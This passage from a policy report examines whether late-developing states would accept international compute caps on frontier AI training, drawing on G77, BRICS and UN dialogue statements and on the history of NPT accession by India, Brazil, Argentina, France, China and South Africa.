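Supporters of a universal cap can point out that the leaders would give up the most. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models trained above 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. Developers in most countries had trained none, so they would lose only a future option, while American companies would have to abandon their business plans. Scher and colleagues list the loss of the United States' technological lead among the drawbacks of their draft. A cap might also improve latecomers' relative position, since few can match the growth of leading training runs. Under a 10^24 FLOP cap, a country with 1,000 H100s could train a new model as large as any the leaders could legally train.

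The objection is that a ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would let the leaders keep the larger models they already have, and go on running and selling them. A leader's best model might have used 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the limit. If better methods cut the compute needed for a given ability sixfold a year, a hundredfold saving takes about two and a half years; at threefold, it takes more than four. A latecomer training at the limit with today's best methods could therefore match only what 10^26 FLOP achieved with methods that old. The research ban would then keep the gap from closing. The leaders would also keep most of the world's chips and the people who know how to use them.

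This objection is strong against Scher and colleagues' draft because its ban is below the frontier. The limit on further training would stop the leaders from improving their old models much, but it would not bring them down to the latecomers' level. Under a ban above the frontier, at 10^27 FLOP, the leaders would eventually have to wait at the limit while others caught up, at least if the others could afford it and obtain the licences that both high-ban proposals require from 10^25. A cap that does more to reduce present danger also gives a larger advantage to whoever trained large models before it took effect.

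Scher and colleagues propose a low compute threshold for safety reasons. Nobody can predict how much compute makes a model dangerous, and they want a margin for improvements that the research ban fails to stop. They would also let old models run, because monitoring every use would be much more intrusive than monitoring training and because nobody can recall the many models already released. These reasons don't imply a wish to hold India or Brazil back, but a government would still have grounds to call the ban a capability cap because of its effect.

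Drafters could narrow the gap by guaranteeing members access to the leaders' existing models at a fixed price, or by giving latecomers seats on the council that sets the threshold. Miotti and Wasil's proposed consortium comes closest to sharing the technology itself. Each of these changes would require the United States and China to give up something they would keep under Scher and colleagues' draft, which depends on both countries joining.

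### How long the limits would last

A late-developing state might accept limits that lock in its current position for five years, but not for thirty. Scher and colleagues propose a treaty of unlimited duration, though its limits could end under certain conditions. These might include a record of solving AI control problems over several years and an internationally monitored project to continue development. They do not settle the conditions, and the council would decide.

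Finke's *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) surveys treaties ranging from the 1922 Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris Agreement. None of them includes a condition that would end the whole treaty once it had achieved its purpose. Finke recommends limits for a fixed period, after which a new organisation would set the conditions for relaxing them. Members could also withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

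A fixed end date for the limits would give a finance minister something to plan around. It would also let leading companies spend the waiting period preparing to train as soon as the limits ended, so the gap with latecomers might reopen within months.

Finke considers a scenario in which NATO members and China have signed a treaty and another state, previously far behind, buys enough chips to train at the treaty's compute limit. Finke suggests a four-month notice period for withdrawal, so that members would "at least have enough time to stay ahead of the non-signatory". There is a safety argument for this, because a careless newcomer could endanger everyone. But a government outside NATO and China would find it hard to tell that argument from a plan to keep it behind.

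### Rules for the leading laboratories only

Some of the most prominent proposals would put no duty on foreign governments. In November 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, outlined American legislation for frontier AI companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*. Companies would have to assess risks, submit to outside testing and accept evaluators on their premises. The US government could block dangerous training, and a company might have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Amodei opposes a general pause.

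A country without frontier AI would give up nothing under these rules, and its own developers could keep training. It would have no vote on the rules and would receive no chips or promised access. The rules would affect it mainly indirectly, since new American models might arrive a few months later and American officials would have more power over which ones arrived.

A delay of two or three months would use up much of the American lead over China, which Finke puts at about seven months, but it would do little to help a country several years behind catch up. The nearest American equivalent of the ceiling complaint came from David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, who called the plan "regulatory capture", according to Axios's *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). The term usually means that established companies have shaped regulation to suit themselves. That accusation is about competition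 between companies, and a Brazilian or Indian start-up that wanted to sell a frontier model in the United States could make it too.

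## What do late-developing states say about safety rules in international talks?

Late-developing states have said almost nothing about compute thresholds in international talks. In the group statements they negotiated in 2025 and 2026, they describe compute as something they lack and want, never as something a rule should measure or limit. They complain about who writes the rules, what it costs to follow them, and which technologies richer countries withhold. Their silence on thresholds is weak evidence that thresholds wouldn't deter them, because nobody has yet asked these governments to sign a treaty that contains one, and diplomats rarely use their speaking time on a clause that isn't in the text.

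### Compute as something to share

In July 2025 the leaders of BRICS, a group of emerging economies founded by Brazil, Russia, India and China, adopted a statement on governing AI. That month the group also welcomed Indonesia as a member and Malaysia and Thailand as partner countries (BRICS, 2025). Four of the five countries that the United States placed under chip licensing rules in November 2026 therefore have some tie to the group.

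The Group of 77 (G77), the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, usually speaks jointly with China. In 2026 Uruguay spoke for it at the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva on 6 and 7 July (G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026)), and in the preparatory talks. The UAE Mission to the UN (2026) aligned itself with the Group in June, although the UAE has larger AI plans than almost any other member. The South Centre, a policy organisation that developing countries set up and run, also spoke in Geneva (South Centre's *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026)).

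The table counts every use of "compute", "computing" and "computational" in six of these statements.

| Statement | Mentions | Subject |
|---|---|---|
| BRICS leaders, July 2025 | 0 | The nearest phrase is access to "critical components" |
| G77, 8 April 2026 | 0 | |
| G77, 8 May 2026 | 5 | Who controls compute, and who lacks it |
| G77, 13 May 2026 | 1 | The energy, water and minerals it uses |
| G77, 6–7 July 2026 | 2 | Who controls it, and gaps to close |
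| South Centre, July 2026 | 1 | Gaps to close |

The word "threshold" appears in none of the six, and neither does any amount of compute.

The meeting's two chairs published a summary with the same emphasis. UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, a page from the UN's technology office, lists the chairs' four areas of agreement and mentions computing power under the one about divides between countries. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published*, from a project that supports civil society groups in digital policy, notes calls for more investment in computing power.

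The UN collected more than 1,500 written submissions before the Geneva meeting. Tanner, Kerry and colleagues (2026) report in *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building first, while most other groups ranked safety first. The ranking does not separate rich governments from poor ones, and a government can want both capacity-building and safety. Still, it helps explain why so few diplomats have discussed specific safety rules.

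Regional and national policies show similar priorities. The African Union's 2024 AI strategy is largely about building capacity, and in April 2025 African governments proposed a $60 billion AI fund. India's AI governance guidelines of November 2025 advise against a new AI law for now, recommend wider access to data and compute, and list "Innovation over Restraint" among their principles. An Indian negotiator applying that principle in treaty talks would probably resist a compute cap. The principle is less useful for predicting India's response to a reporting threshold, which restrains very little.

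### What they object to

The G77 came closest to criticising safety rules on 13 May, when its members asked in a preparatory session on safe and trustworthy AI that common approaches should not "impose standards that many countries may lack the capacity to implement". A reporting threshold of 10^25 or 10^26 FLOP addresses this worry about money and expertise fairly well, because it exempts every developer too small to reach it.

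BRICS leaders worried instead that standards might become "barriers to market entry for smaller companies and developing economies". They also asserted that all countries, at any stage of development, have "the right to benefit from, develop, and use AI". A government could cite that right against a compute cap, which would stop it from developing the largest models, but it would have a weaker case against a duty to report.

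In their one passage on artificial general intelligence (AI that can match people across most tasks), the leaders call for a prudent approach and warn that the technology could create new forms of dependence if a few actors control it. At the same summit, President Lula of Brazil warned more bluntly against "a tool of manipulation in the hands of millionaires" (quoted in D'Auria, *Artificial intelligence must not be a privilege for the few*). These fears are a reason to oppose the strictest draft treaty, which would let the leading companies keep the large models they already have.

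The G77 is more demanding than the United States on binding rules for companies. On 8 May G77 members called voluntary approaches insufficient for systemic risks, and five days later they asked for stronger accountability for technology companies. A reporting threshold is a rule of that kind. A country with no frontier developer would give up nothing under it, and its officials might learn something about the foreign models its citizens use. But the G77 also said that talk of accountability and oversight can only be meaningful alongside concrete efforts such as technology transfer on preferential terms, better access to finance, and infrastructure.

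Campaign groups from the same countries want outright bans based on what an AI system does. In *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026), the Global South Alliance asks governments to agree on "AI red lines" around unacceptable applications. According to Third World Network, the Alliance and the Global Digital Justice Forum jointly called for a worldwide moratorium on the sale and use of systems such as social scoring, spyware and AI-driven autonomous weapons. CADE reports that they also want a "CERN for AI", a shared computing facility modelled on the European particle physics laboratory and open to researchers from developing countries.

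The Global Digital Justice Forum's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (2026) proposes making "common but differentiated responsibilities", a principle from climate law, the basic norm for AI. Under this principle, all countries share a goal but richer ones have heavier duties. This is the idea that would change a compute treaty most, and it might mean a higher threshold or a later deadline for latecomers. A safety regulator would dislike both, because a dangerous model is just as dangerous when trained in a poorer country.

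The statement closest to a complaint about regulating too early came from Nambaryn Enkhbayar, a former president of Mongolia, at China's main AI conference in July 2026. *China AI summit hears Global South needs equal access* (Chen, 2026) quotes him as saying that governance is "not about regulating at the very beginning", because countries first need the chance to take part in the AI economy. His presidency ended in 2009, and he did not speak for Mongolia's government.

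### The safety session in Geneva

The Geneva meeting held a session on safe, secure and trustworthy AI on its second morning. Three late-developing or middle-income states with large AI ambitions spoke early in the session, and none mentioned compute thresholds, according to the UN's automatic transcript, *Thematic discussion 3*.

Eugênio Garcia, speaking for Brazil, defended each country's freedom to regulate. He supported independent audits and human control over AI decisions, but insisted that developing countries should help write the rules and that "interoperability must not be confused with regulatory uniformity", meaning that national rules can work together without being identical. A worldwide cap on training would conflict with this position at any level, because a cap has to be the same everywhere to work.

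South Africa's delegate was less protective of sovereignty and warned that pursuing it could lead to uneven standards. The delegate also credited several existing frameworks, including the EU's AI Act, with helping to set a shared baseline on safety. The delegate didn't object that the Act's reporting threshold would hold South Africa back, but the speech was short and didn't discuss the Act's contents.

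The Emirati speaker, a science and technology adviser at the foreign ministry, complained that countries have too few shared regulatory mechanisms. The adviser said that regulators in different countries mean different things by "high-risk AI", and that no legal duty ensures that regulators in one country learn of a failure in another. The adviser wanted commitments that are "verifiable and not just declared in statements" and that respect states' different starting points, but also warned that a single standard could sink to the lowest common denominator and hold back innovation. This is a fairly open attitude to shared rules, at least on reporting, for a government with a 5-gigawatt AI campus under way.

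Leonardo Cervera Navas, of the EU's data protection supervisor, wanted more uniformity than any of them. He compared AI to civil aviation, where the same safety rules apply in Kabul and New York. Costa Rica's co-chair proposed a compromise in which countries would agree on minimum standards for documentation, testing and incident reporting, and each would introduce them as its institutions allowed.

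Some people who might have objected could not attend. An Indian research centre on responsible AI sent a substitute because its speaker, Geetha Raju, could not get a visa at short notice.

### Export controls and the nuclear comparison

The G77 has complained about restrictions on technology, but only in general terms. In April, G77 members asked the Dialogue to discuss how "unilateral coercive measures" affect developing countries' ability to build AI. At the UN, this phrase mostly means economic sanctions, and the Group did not say whether it includes chip controls. On 8 May it went further and said that "measures that restrict technology flows" could widen the AI divide. It also asked that AI governance "support, rather than constrain, development pathways".

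Of these statements, that speech comes closest to linking export controls to AI rules, since it contains both complaints. But the Group made it in sessions on development and the AI divide, and did not mention restrictions on technology flows in the safety session five days later. The Group's diplomats, at least, seem to keep the two subjects apart. The statements are harder to interpret because China is the main target of American chip controls and its views help shape any statement made jointly with it. Brazil or India might have chosen other words.

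Comparisons with nuclear technology come mostly from commentators. Ahmad (2026), in *From Atoms for Peace to AI for Allies*, an essay in Pakistan's Express Tribune, likens American chip policy to President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology with countries that accepted oversight. Ahmad argues that the United States only leased its nuclear expertise and could withdraw it, as Pakistan found when American sanctions followed its nuclear programme. Ahmad sees the same arrangement in American offers of "sovereign" AI that runs on American chips under American rules, and in Washington's brief withdrawal of two Anthropic models from foreign users in June 2026.

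The essay is a journalist's opinion, not a statement of Pakistan's policy, and it criticizes export policy rather than a treaty. Ahmad complains that a Commerce Department memo can change the terms overnight, so a university or a health ministry cannot plan around them. A compute threshold in a treaty would be harder to change, although some drafts would let Washington and Beijing change it on their own.

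None of the six official statements mentions nuclear weapons or the NPT, or uses the word "apartheid", which critics of the NPT have long applied to its two classes of members. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy and a former Indian ambassador on disarmament, said in Geneva that the usual multilateral model was a product of the 1950s that works well in some fields, but that AI was "a different beast". The International Atomic Energy Agency dates from that decade, though Gill did not name it.

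### Who signs, and who declines

If safety language put latecomers off, their names should be missing from the declarations of the international AI summits. Mostly they are there.

| Text | Who signed or agreed | Duties |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU, including Brazil, India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | None |
| Seoul ministerial statement, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU, including India, Indonesia, Saudi Arabia and the Emirates | None, but ministers promised work on risk thresholds |
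| Paris summit statement, February 2025 | About 60 signatories, including India and China, without the United States and the United Kingdom | None |
| UN General Assembly resolution 79/325, August 2025 | All members, by consensus | None for developers; it set up the Global Dialogue |
| New Delhi declaration, February 2026 | 86 countries, including the United States and China | None |
| Council of Europe AI convention, opened September 2024 | First signatories: the EU, the United States, the United Kingdom, Israel and six smaller European states | Binding on countries that ratify it; no compute threshold |

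The Seoul statement is the most relevant to thresholds. Ministers agreed to work on identifying the point at which a frontier model's risks would be severe without safeguards. The statement was non-binding and defined the threshold by risk, with no FLOP figure. But India and the United Arab Emirates, by signing it, endorsed the principle that a sufficiently dangerous model should trigger extra duties, while China did not sign.

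The best-known refusals to sign came from two leading powers, Britain and the United States. In Paris, the British government said the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security enough, and Vice President JD Vance warned the summit against excessive regulation. The text set no limits on anyone, and by then the summits had turned away from safety. Chesterman (2026), in *Architecture Without an Architect?*, recalls that many attendees thought the Paris meeting resembled a trade show, so India's signature there is poor evidence that India supports safety rules.

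The United States did sign the New Delhi declaration a year later, but that text had even less in it. The Star's *Global summit calls for 'secure, trustworthy and robust AI'* (2026) reports that the declaration contained no concrete commitments to regulate AI and highlighted voluntary initiatives. Critics thought it too generic to protect the public. Its eighty-six signatures are therefore weak evidence of how many governments would accept a rule that burdens them.

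States also sign rival texts with little difficulty. Tanner and colleagues count 24 signatories of Pax Silica, the American-led declaration on AI supply chains, by late June 2026. They include India and the Emirates, which also belong to BRICS, and Kazakhstan, a BRICS partner country that joined Pax Silica that month. In July, 29 countries signed an agreement in Shanghai to create the World AI Cooperation Organization, which China proposed and expects to host in the city. Chinese officials describe it as a platform for cooperation on innovation, and President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. Presented this way, the organisation competes for members by offering benefits. If it ever set limits on compute, the signatories would face a different decision from the one they made in July.

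The only binding treaty in the table offers almost no test of whether late-developing states would join, because few of them had the chance to sign. Countries outside the Council of Europe that did not help negotiate the convention can join only by invitation after it enters into force, so the absence of India or Indonesia is not a refusal. Such exclusion is common. Chesterman cites a 2024 UN estimate that only the seven G7 members were party to all seven leading AI governance initiatives, while a hundred states were party to none. Most missing signatures from developing countries show only that those countries were not asked to join.

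### What researchers think these states want

In *Can Apparent Bystanders Distinctively Shape an Outcome?* (2023), Abungu, Malonza and Adan of the ILINA Program, an African AI safety research group, argued that countries such as India, Singapore and Brazil would matter more to AI safety than most experts assumed. Their technical reasons are that these countries could host the data centres that train dangerous models, supply the workers whose ratings teach models how to behave, or adapt open models into riskier ones. Their political reason is that developing countries have often changed treaties from the inside.

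In two of their examples, countries that objected to the terms of an agreement kept negotiating and got better ones. The first is the 2015 Paris climate agreement. India, then the world's third-largest emitter and reliant on coal, argued that poorer countries needed room to grow. Under the final text, developed countries should lead with absolute, economy-wide emissions cuts, while developing countries are only encouraged to move toward them. The second is the World Trade Organization's patent agreement, which required 20 years of protection for medicines. During the AIDS crisis, African governments led a campaign that won a 2001 declaration confirming that countries could license cheaper copies, and in 2003 poor countries without drug factories gained the right to import them.

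Abungu and colleagues feared that the same skill could weaken AI safety. If governments came to believe that highly capable AI was crucial for development, they might press for looser international rules and relax their own to attract AI companies. The G77 and the South Centre did open their case in Geneva by calling AI "first and foremost" a development issue, but neither asked for looser rules on frontier models, and the G77 wanted binding safeguards. That may change once a treaty would impose burdens on them, as the climate agreement would have on India.

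Their own proposals show that strict rules also have support outside rich countries. They want developers in the global South who adapt the most advanced open models to assess and report the risks, with lighter tests for small firms. If the risks look severe, developers would need government approval before release, which amounts to a licensing rule based on capability. They also advised rich countries to include the South from the start, since governments that had to push for a voice would become deeply suspicious of the result.

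*The Differentiated Global South* (Cai and Guan, 2026), published for the Shanghai conference, warns against treating late-developing countries as one bloc and sorts them by capability and by what they want from AI governance. Most African Union members put development first, Southeast Asian states try to balance competing rules, and Pacific and Caribbean island states mostly work through regional and UN institutions. India, Brazil, the Emirates and Saudi Arabia form a "sovereignty-shaping" type that wants technological and regulatory autonomy. These four are also the most likely to own a computer large enough for a threshold to matter. Cai and Guan work at Fudan University in Shanghai and have some interest in the South looking to new institutions, but they conclude that the South will probably not act as a third pole. They expect loose cooperation on particular issues, beginning with affordable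 computing power.

For a country that wants autonomy, the value of its own compute depends on how AI develops. *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Sam Winter-Levy, Alasdair Phillips-Robins and Teddy Tawil, Carnegie Endowment, 2026) sets out four scenarios for countries other than the United States and China, based on how fast the best models improve and on the "frontier premium", the gap between those models and open or cheap alternatives. In "Chokepoint World", progress is fast and the gap is large. Large amounts of compute bring dramatic gains, one or a few companies keep their methods secret, and Washington has reason and power to restrict access. The other three scenarios, "Tiered Access", "Transform or Die" and "Adopt for Advantage", cover the remaining combinations.

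The same compute cap would affect a latecomer very differently in these worlds. Where the premium is small, a country can run an open model nearly as good as the best, so it loses little from a limit on its own training. Where the premium is large and comes from compute, the limit may determine whether the country has advanced AI of its own at all. Winter-Levy and two co-authors recommend that governments look for leverage in the AI supply chain, since that helps in almost every scenario, and keep their options open where the right choice isn't clear. A government that took this advice would be wary of a cap with no end date, even if it had no plans to reach the cap.

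## Which states refused to join the nuclear non-proliferation treaty, and why?

India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the NPT, and all three built nuclear weapons. Brazil, Argentina, South Africa, France and China stayed out for more than twenty years and joined in the 1990s. Almost every other government joined despite the treaty's unequal terms, but most members gave up little because they had no prospect of building a bomb. States that could have built one are a better guide to how a country with serious AI ambitions might treat a compute cap. Most of them joined too, some only after suppliers threatened to cut off their nuclear trade.

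### The bargain and the cut-off date

Ireland and other states had been calling for a non-proliferation treaty since the 1950s, but Gibbons (2021) writes that the United States and the Soviet Union took longer to weigh the risks of nuclear weapons spreading and began drafting the treaty only in the mid-1960s. The two countries with the largest arsenals therefore wrote the rules, which let them keep their weapons.

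Five articles of the *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT)*, published by the UN's disarmament office (UNODA), contain the core of the bargain. Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states from giving nuclear weapons to anyone or helping any other state make them. Article II forbids all other members from receiving nuclear weapons, making them or seeking help to make them. The ban also covers "other nuclear explosive devices", which in 1968 included explosives for digging canals and harbours, a use that American and Soviet engineers were then testing.

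Article III requires members without nuclear weapons, but not the five weapon states, to accept IAEA safeguards (inspections and accounting) on all their nuclear material. It also bars every member from exporting nuclear material, or equipment made for producing it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless safeguards cover the material.

Two articles are meant to compensate the states that give up the bomb. Article IV confirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to help develop it where they can, with consideration for developing areas. Article VI commits every member to negotiate in good faith on ending the arms race "at an early date" and on nuclear disarmament, but sets no deadline.

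Article IX defines a nuclear-weapon state as one that had made and exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967. Five states had done so, most recently China in October 1964. A state that tested later can join only by giving up its weapons. Latecomers have almost no chance of changing the date, because an amendment needs the votes of a majority of members, including all five nuclear-weapon states and every member then on the IAEA's board.

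The NPT separates early from late developers more plainly than any other major treaty. It sorts states by whether they had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967, whereas a compute cap would apply the same limit to everyone. The strictest draft AI treaty is the closest to the NPT, because the leading developers would keep the large models they had already trained.

### Who voted for it and who joined

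In June 1968 the UN General Assembly endorsed the treaty's text by 95 votes to 4, with 21 abstentions. The roll call that the IAEA printed with the treaty shows that Albania, Cuba, Tanzania and Zambia voted against it, and that the abstainers included Argentina, Brazil, France and India.

About sixty states signed the treaty on the first day, 1 July 1968, and it took effect in March 1970. Roughly 100 states had joined by the end of 1977, about 140 by 1990 and 178 by 1995. The UN now counts 191 parties, including North Korea, which joined in 1985 and announced its withdrawal in 2003. The only UN members that have never joined are India, Israel, Pakistan and South Sudan. South Sudan became independent in 2011 and has no nuclear programme.

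The 1968 vote predicted delay much better than permanent refusal. Of the 25 states that abstained or voted against the treaty, 24 eventually joined, though 11 of the 25 waited until 1990 or later. Only India is still outside. Voting for the treaty did not guarantee joining either, since Israel, Pakistan and South Africa all voted for it and then stayed out. Votes and declarations on AI should therefore be read with caution, because they commit governments to even less than a vote on a finished treaty.

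Some states that joined late had no nuclear ambitions to protect. Tanzania and Zambia voted against the treaty and waited 23 years to join, although neither was close to building a bomb. South Africa's membership probably mattered more to them than any principled objection to the treaty's unequal terms. South Africa was a hostile neighbour whose nuclear programme worried them, and both joined in the same few months of 1991 as it did.

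### India

Indian diplomats objected to unequal terms before the treaty was written. In 1965 India and seven other non-aligned countries sponsored a UN resolution calling for a treaty with "an acceptable balance of mutual responsibilities and obligations" between nuclear and non-nuclear powers. India thought the 1968 text lacked this balance because it let the weapon states go on building bombs without limit while everyone else accepted a permanent ban and inspections.

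V. C. Trivedi, who negotiated for India in Geneva, also objected to limits on civilian technology. In 1967 he said that countries without the bomb could tolerate "a nuclear weapons apartheid, but not an atomic apartheid" in their economic development. This was mainly a complaint about the ban on peaceful explosions, which the five weapon states could still carry out. The objection is very close to the capability cap reading of a compute threshold, because Trivedi would accept unequal weapons but not a rule that might hold back India's industry.

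India also had a military reason to keep the option of building nuclear weapons. China had defeated it in a border war in 1962 and tested a nuclear bomb two years later. Indian officials asked the nuclear powers for guarantees against a Chinese attack but received none they considered reliable. In April 1968 Prime Minister Indira Gandhi told parliament that India would be guided by its "self-enlightenment and the considerations of national security". India exploded a nuclear device in 1974, which it called peaceful, and openly tested weapons in 1998.

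It is hard to tell how much the treaty's discrimination mattered to India apart from its military concerns. India has joined agreements that bind everyone equally, including the 1963 ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere and the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, under which it destroyed its own stockpile. That suggests its complaint about discrimination was sincere. But the equal nuclear treaty India wanted would also have disarmed China, which would have met its military objection as well as its moral one.

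The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 is in some ways a closer match for a compute cap than the NPT, because it bans nuclear explosions by every member, with no favoured group. India's negotiator, Arundhati Ghose, still told the General Assembly that India would not sign this "unequal" treaty, "not now, nor later". The United States had carried out more than a thousand tests by then and could use the data in computer simulations, whereas India had carried out one. India also wanted a deadline for disarmament. *Multilateralism, Bilateralism, and Exclusion in the Nuclear Proliferation Regime* (Verdier, 2008) cites a scholar who thinks India refused both treaties chiefly because the spread of weapons, rather than the existing arsenals, was treated as the main threat.

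A ban on training above 10^24 FLOP would also come after the leaders had far exceeded that limit, so an Indian negotiator could reuse much of Ghose's argument. But India also had the military motive in 1996, since it tested again 20 months later.

In 2008 the countries that export nuclear technology exempted India from their rule against trade with states that refuse full inspections, even though India had not joined the treaty. Potter (2010), in *The NPT & the sources of nuclear restraint*, reports that diplomats from several recent member states said privately that their governments would have hesitated to join had they foreseen the exemption. A country that expects a similar exemption from a compute treaty has a reason not to join, at least if it is as large and strategically useful as India.

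### Brazil and Argentina

Argentina called the NPT "the disarmament of the disarmed", which the Arms Control Association's *THE NPT AT 50* quotes among early complaints that the treaty was unfair and offered too little security. João Augusto de Araújo Castro, a senior Brazilian diplomat, made a broader argument in the early 1970s, that the treaty was part of a "freezing of world power" by the states already at the top. Of the official objections to the NPT, this is the closest to a finance minister's fear of a compute ceiling, because it was more about Brazil's future rank than any particular weapon.

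Argentina and Brazil wanted to enrich uranium, a process that can supply either power stations or bombs, and to have the right to carry out peaceful nuclear explosions. Argentina announced in 1983 that it could enrich uranium, and Brazil followed in 1987. The two had been rivals for influence in South America for generations, and each feared that the other would build a bomb first.

The rivalry between Argentina and Brazil eased before either country changed its position on the treaty. A 1979 agreement settled their dispute over dams on the Paraná river, and a nuclear cooperation agreement followed in 1980. Civilian presidents replaced military rulers in Argentina in 1983 and in Brazil in 1985. The new presidents began visiting each other's secret enrichment plants. In 1990 President Fernando Collor of Brazil publicly closed a deep shaft that the military had dug for a nuclear test. In 1991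 the two countries set up a joint agency through which each side's inspectors check the other's plants. They then also accepted IAEA inspections.

Argentina and Brazil had already given up what the NPT prohibits by the time they joined, Argentina in 1995 and Brazil in 1998. The treaty still had the same cut-off date for counting as a nuclear-weapon state, and the five states that qualified still had the same privileges. Brazil still objected, and its Congress approved accession on the understanding that the weapon states would take effective steps towards disarmament.

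Economic policy probably also played a part. Brazil and Argentina were both opening their economies in the early 1990s and wanted foreign investment and technology. The political scientist Etel Solingen, whose work Potter summarises, finds that governments favouring trade and foreign investment are less likely to pursue nuclear weapons, and that security guarantees played no part in either country's change of policy. Verdier gives more weight to the exporters, which tightened their controls after 1991 and made it harder to stay outside the treaty.

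Brazil and Argentina come close to meeting all the conditions for deterrence. The limit would have bound their programmes, officials described it as unfair or as a ceiling, and both countries stayed out for more than 25 years. But the evidence doesn't show that they would have joined an equal treaty while they still distrusted each other. They joined after the distrust had faded, with the limit unchanged, so the ceiling argument alone does not seem to have been enough to keep them out.

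### France, China and South Africa

| State | First nuclear test | Status under the cut-off | Position in 1968 | Joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| France | 1960 | Nuclear-weapon state | Abstained, but promised to behave as if it were a member | 1992 |
| China | 1964 | Nuclear-weapon state | Outside the UN; called the treaty a superpower plot to keep a monopoly | 1992 |
| South Africa | No confirmed test | Non-nuclear-weapon state | Voted in favour | 1991 |

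France and China stayed out although the treaty would have recognised their arsenals. They objected to American and Soviet dominance, and joining would have brought them few benefits they didn't already have. Their refusal shows that a government may reject a treaty over status even when its terms favour that government, which is useful to remember when weighing other countries' complaints. Both decided to join in 1991, as the Cold War ended and the Gulf War made the spread of nuclear weapons a more urgent issue.

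South Africa secretly built six bombs after the cut-off date, so it could join only by dismantling them. It did so as the Cold War in southern Africa wound down and its government tried to end the country's isolation over apartheid. Verdier also partly credits American diplomacy. Potter notes that South Africa is the only country to have eliminated weapons it had built itself, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up weapons inherited from the Soviet Union.

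### Fuel, reactors and guarantees

Several borderline states joined the NPT because others pressed them to, though Washington did little pressing at first. President Nixon said in 1969 that there should be no "arm twisting" over the treaty. *The smiling Buddha effect* (O'Mahoney, 2020) finds that his adviser Henry Kissinger secretly told Japan that the United States did not want it to ratify, so that China would stay unsure of Japan's nuclear intentions.

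India's nuclear test in 1974 changed this. Using declassified documents, O'Mahoney shows that American officials encouraged Japan and Italy to believe that their supplies of nuclear fuel and technology depended on ratification. Canada was blunter and made uranium for Italy and reactors for South Korea conditional on ratification. South Korea and Italy ratified in 1975 and Japan in 1976. Supplies were not the only consideration, since Japan, for instance, was also negotiating with the IAEA over inspections. The threats provoked little of the public anger about discrimination that India and Argentina had expressed, and in Italy and Japan the strongest domestic opposition to ratification came from people who wanted to keep the option of building a bomb.

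All three countries depended on imported nuclear technology, much as Malaysia and Brazil now depend on imported AI chips. Canada could also apply pressure without having to justify nuclear weapons of its own, since it had none. The Netherlands or Japan, which make equipment that chip factories need, might play a similar role in AI.

Andrew Coe and Jane Vaynman (2015) offer a theory of why such pressure worked. They argue that the two superpowers agreed to force reluctant states to comply, including their own allies, because early proliferation had disrupted their alliances. The superpowers could sustain this only because most states complied voluntarily in return for the treaty's benefits. Coe and Vaynman support the theory with the record of the superpowers' negotiations and data on how they reacted when states failed to join or broke the rules. The theory implies that the treaty substantially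 reduced the spread of nuclear weapons, and that the superpowers could not sustain enforcement if a large share of states resisted.

### Which countries were slow to sign?

In a 2004 working paper, *Leaders and Laggards*, Christopher Way and Karthika Sasikumar studied when countries ratified the treaty, using data from 1968 to 2000. They used event-history models, which estimate how a country's characteristics affect its chance of ratifying at a given time if it has not already done so. According to Potter, they found that countries joined fairly quickly if they had peaceful surroundings or would have found a bomb too difficult or expensive. Countries that had more to lose by giving up the option tended to join late.

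Verdier explains this pattern with a simple model. Suppose a country would gain influence worth *z* by having a bomb when its rival has none. Building the bomb costs *c*, the penalty for staying outside the treaty is *d*, and the reward for joining is *a*. The country joins if

*a* ≥ *z* − *c* − *d*

A country with *z* = 10, *c* = 4 and *d* = 2 needs a reward of at least 4. If it is richer and can afford the bomb more easily, say with *c* = 1, it needs at least 7. A country with no serious rival might have *z* = 1. With the original *c* and *d*, its minimum reward is −5, so it would join without a reward and even accept some inconvenience. Verdier suggests that Mexico, Senegal and Morocco, among others, would probably have accepted less than the treaty gave them.

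The treaty's founders could not sensibly offer every country the reward that the most reluctant one needed to join. They made a modest general offer in the treaty and added private deals, mainly defence guarantees, for countries that needed more. When a country would have required too large a deal, they left it out and penalised it.

Verdier tested these ideas on 157 countries up to 2002, leaving out the five recognised nuclear powers. The estimates below show how each characteristic changed the rate at which countries ratified.

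| Characteristic | Change in the rate of ratification |
|---|---|
| A long-running military rivalry with another state | 41% lower |
| A formal American or Soviet defence guarantee, outside the Latin American Rio Pact | 71% higher |
| Income per person one standard deviation above average | 35% lower |
| Population one standard deviation above average | 23% lower |
| American aid per person one standard deviation above average | 4% higher |
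| The years 1991 to 2002, compared with earlier years | 131% higher |

Rich and populous countries were slower to join, which fits the idea that those closest to having a bomb had the most to lose. Latin American members of the Rio Pact, an alliance with the United States, also joined at a much lower rate, and Verdier has no ready explanation. Latin America's own 1967 treaty banning nuclear weapons from the region may have made the NPT less urgent there. Verdier also found no sign in the main model of the peer pressure that optimists about AI treaties sometimes count on, in which countries join faster as membership grows.

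These are correlations, and the data do not measure resentment. A rich country with a rival might have stayed out because it wanted a bomb, because it found the treaty insulting, or both. Resentment alone is still a poor explanation, because the treaty treated the other non-nuclear states just as unequally and most of them joined faster.

### Did signing change anything?

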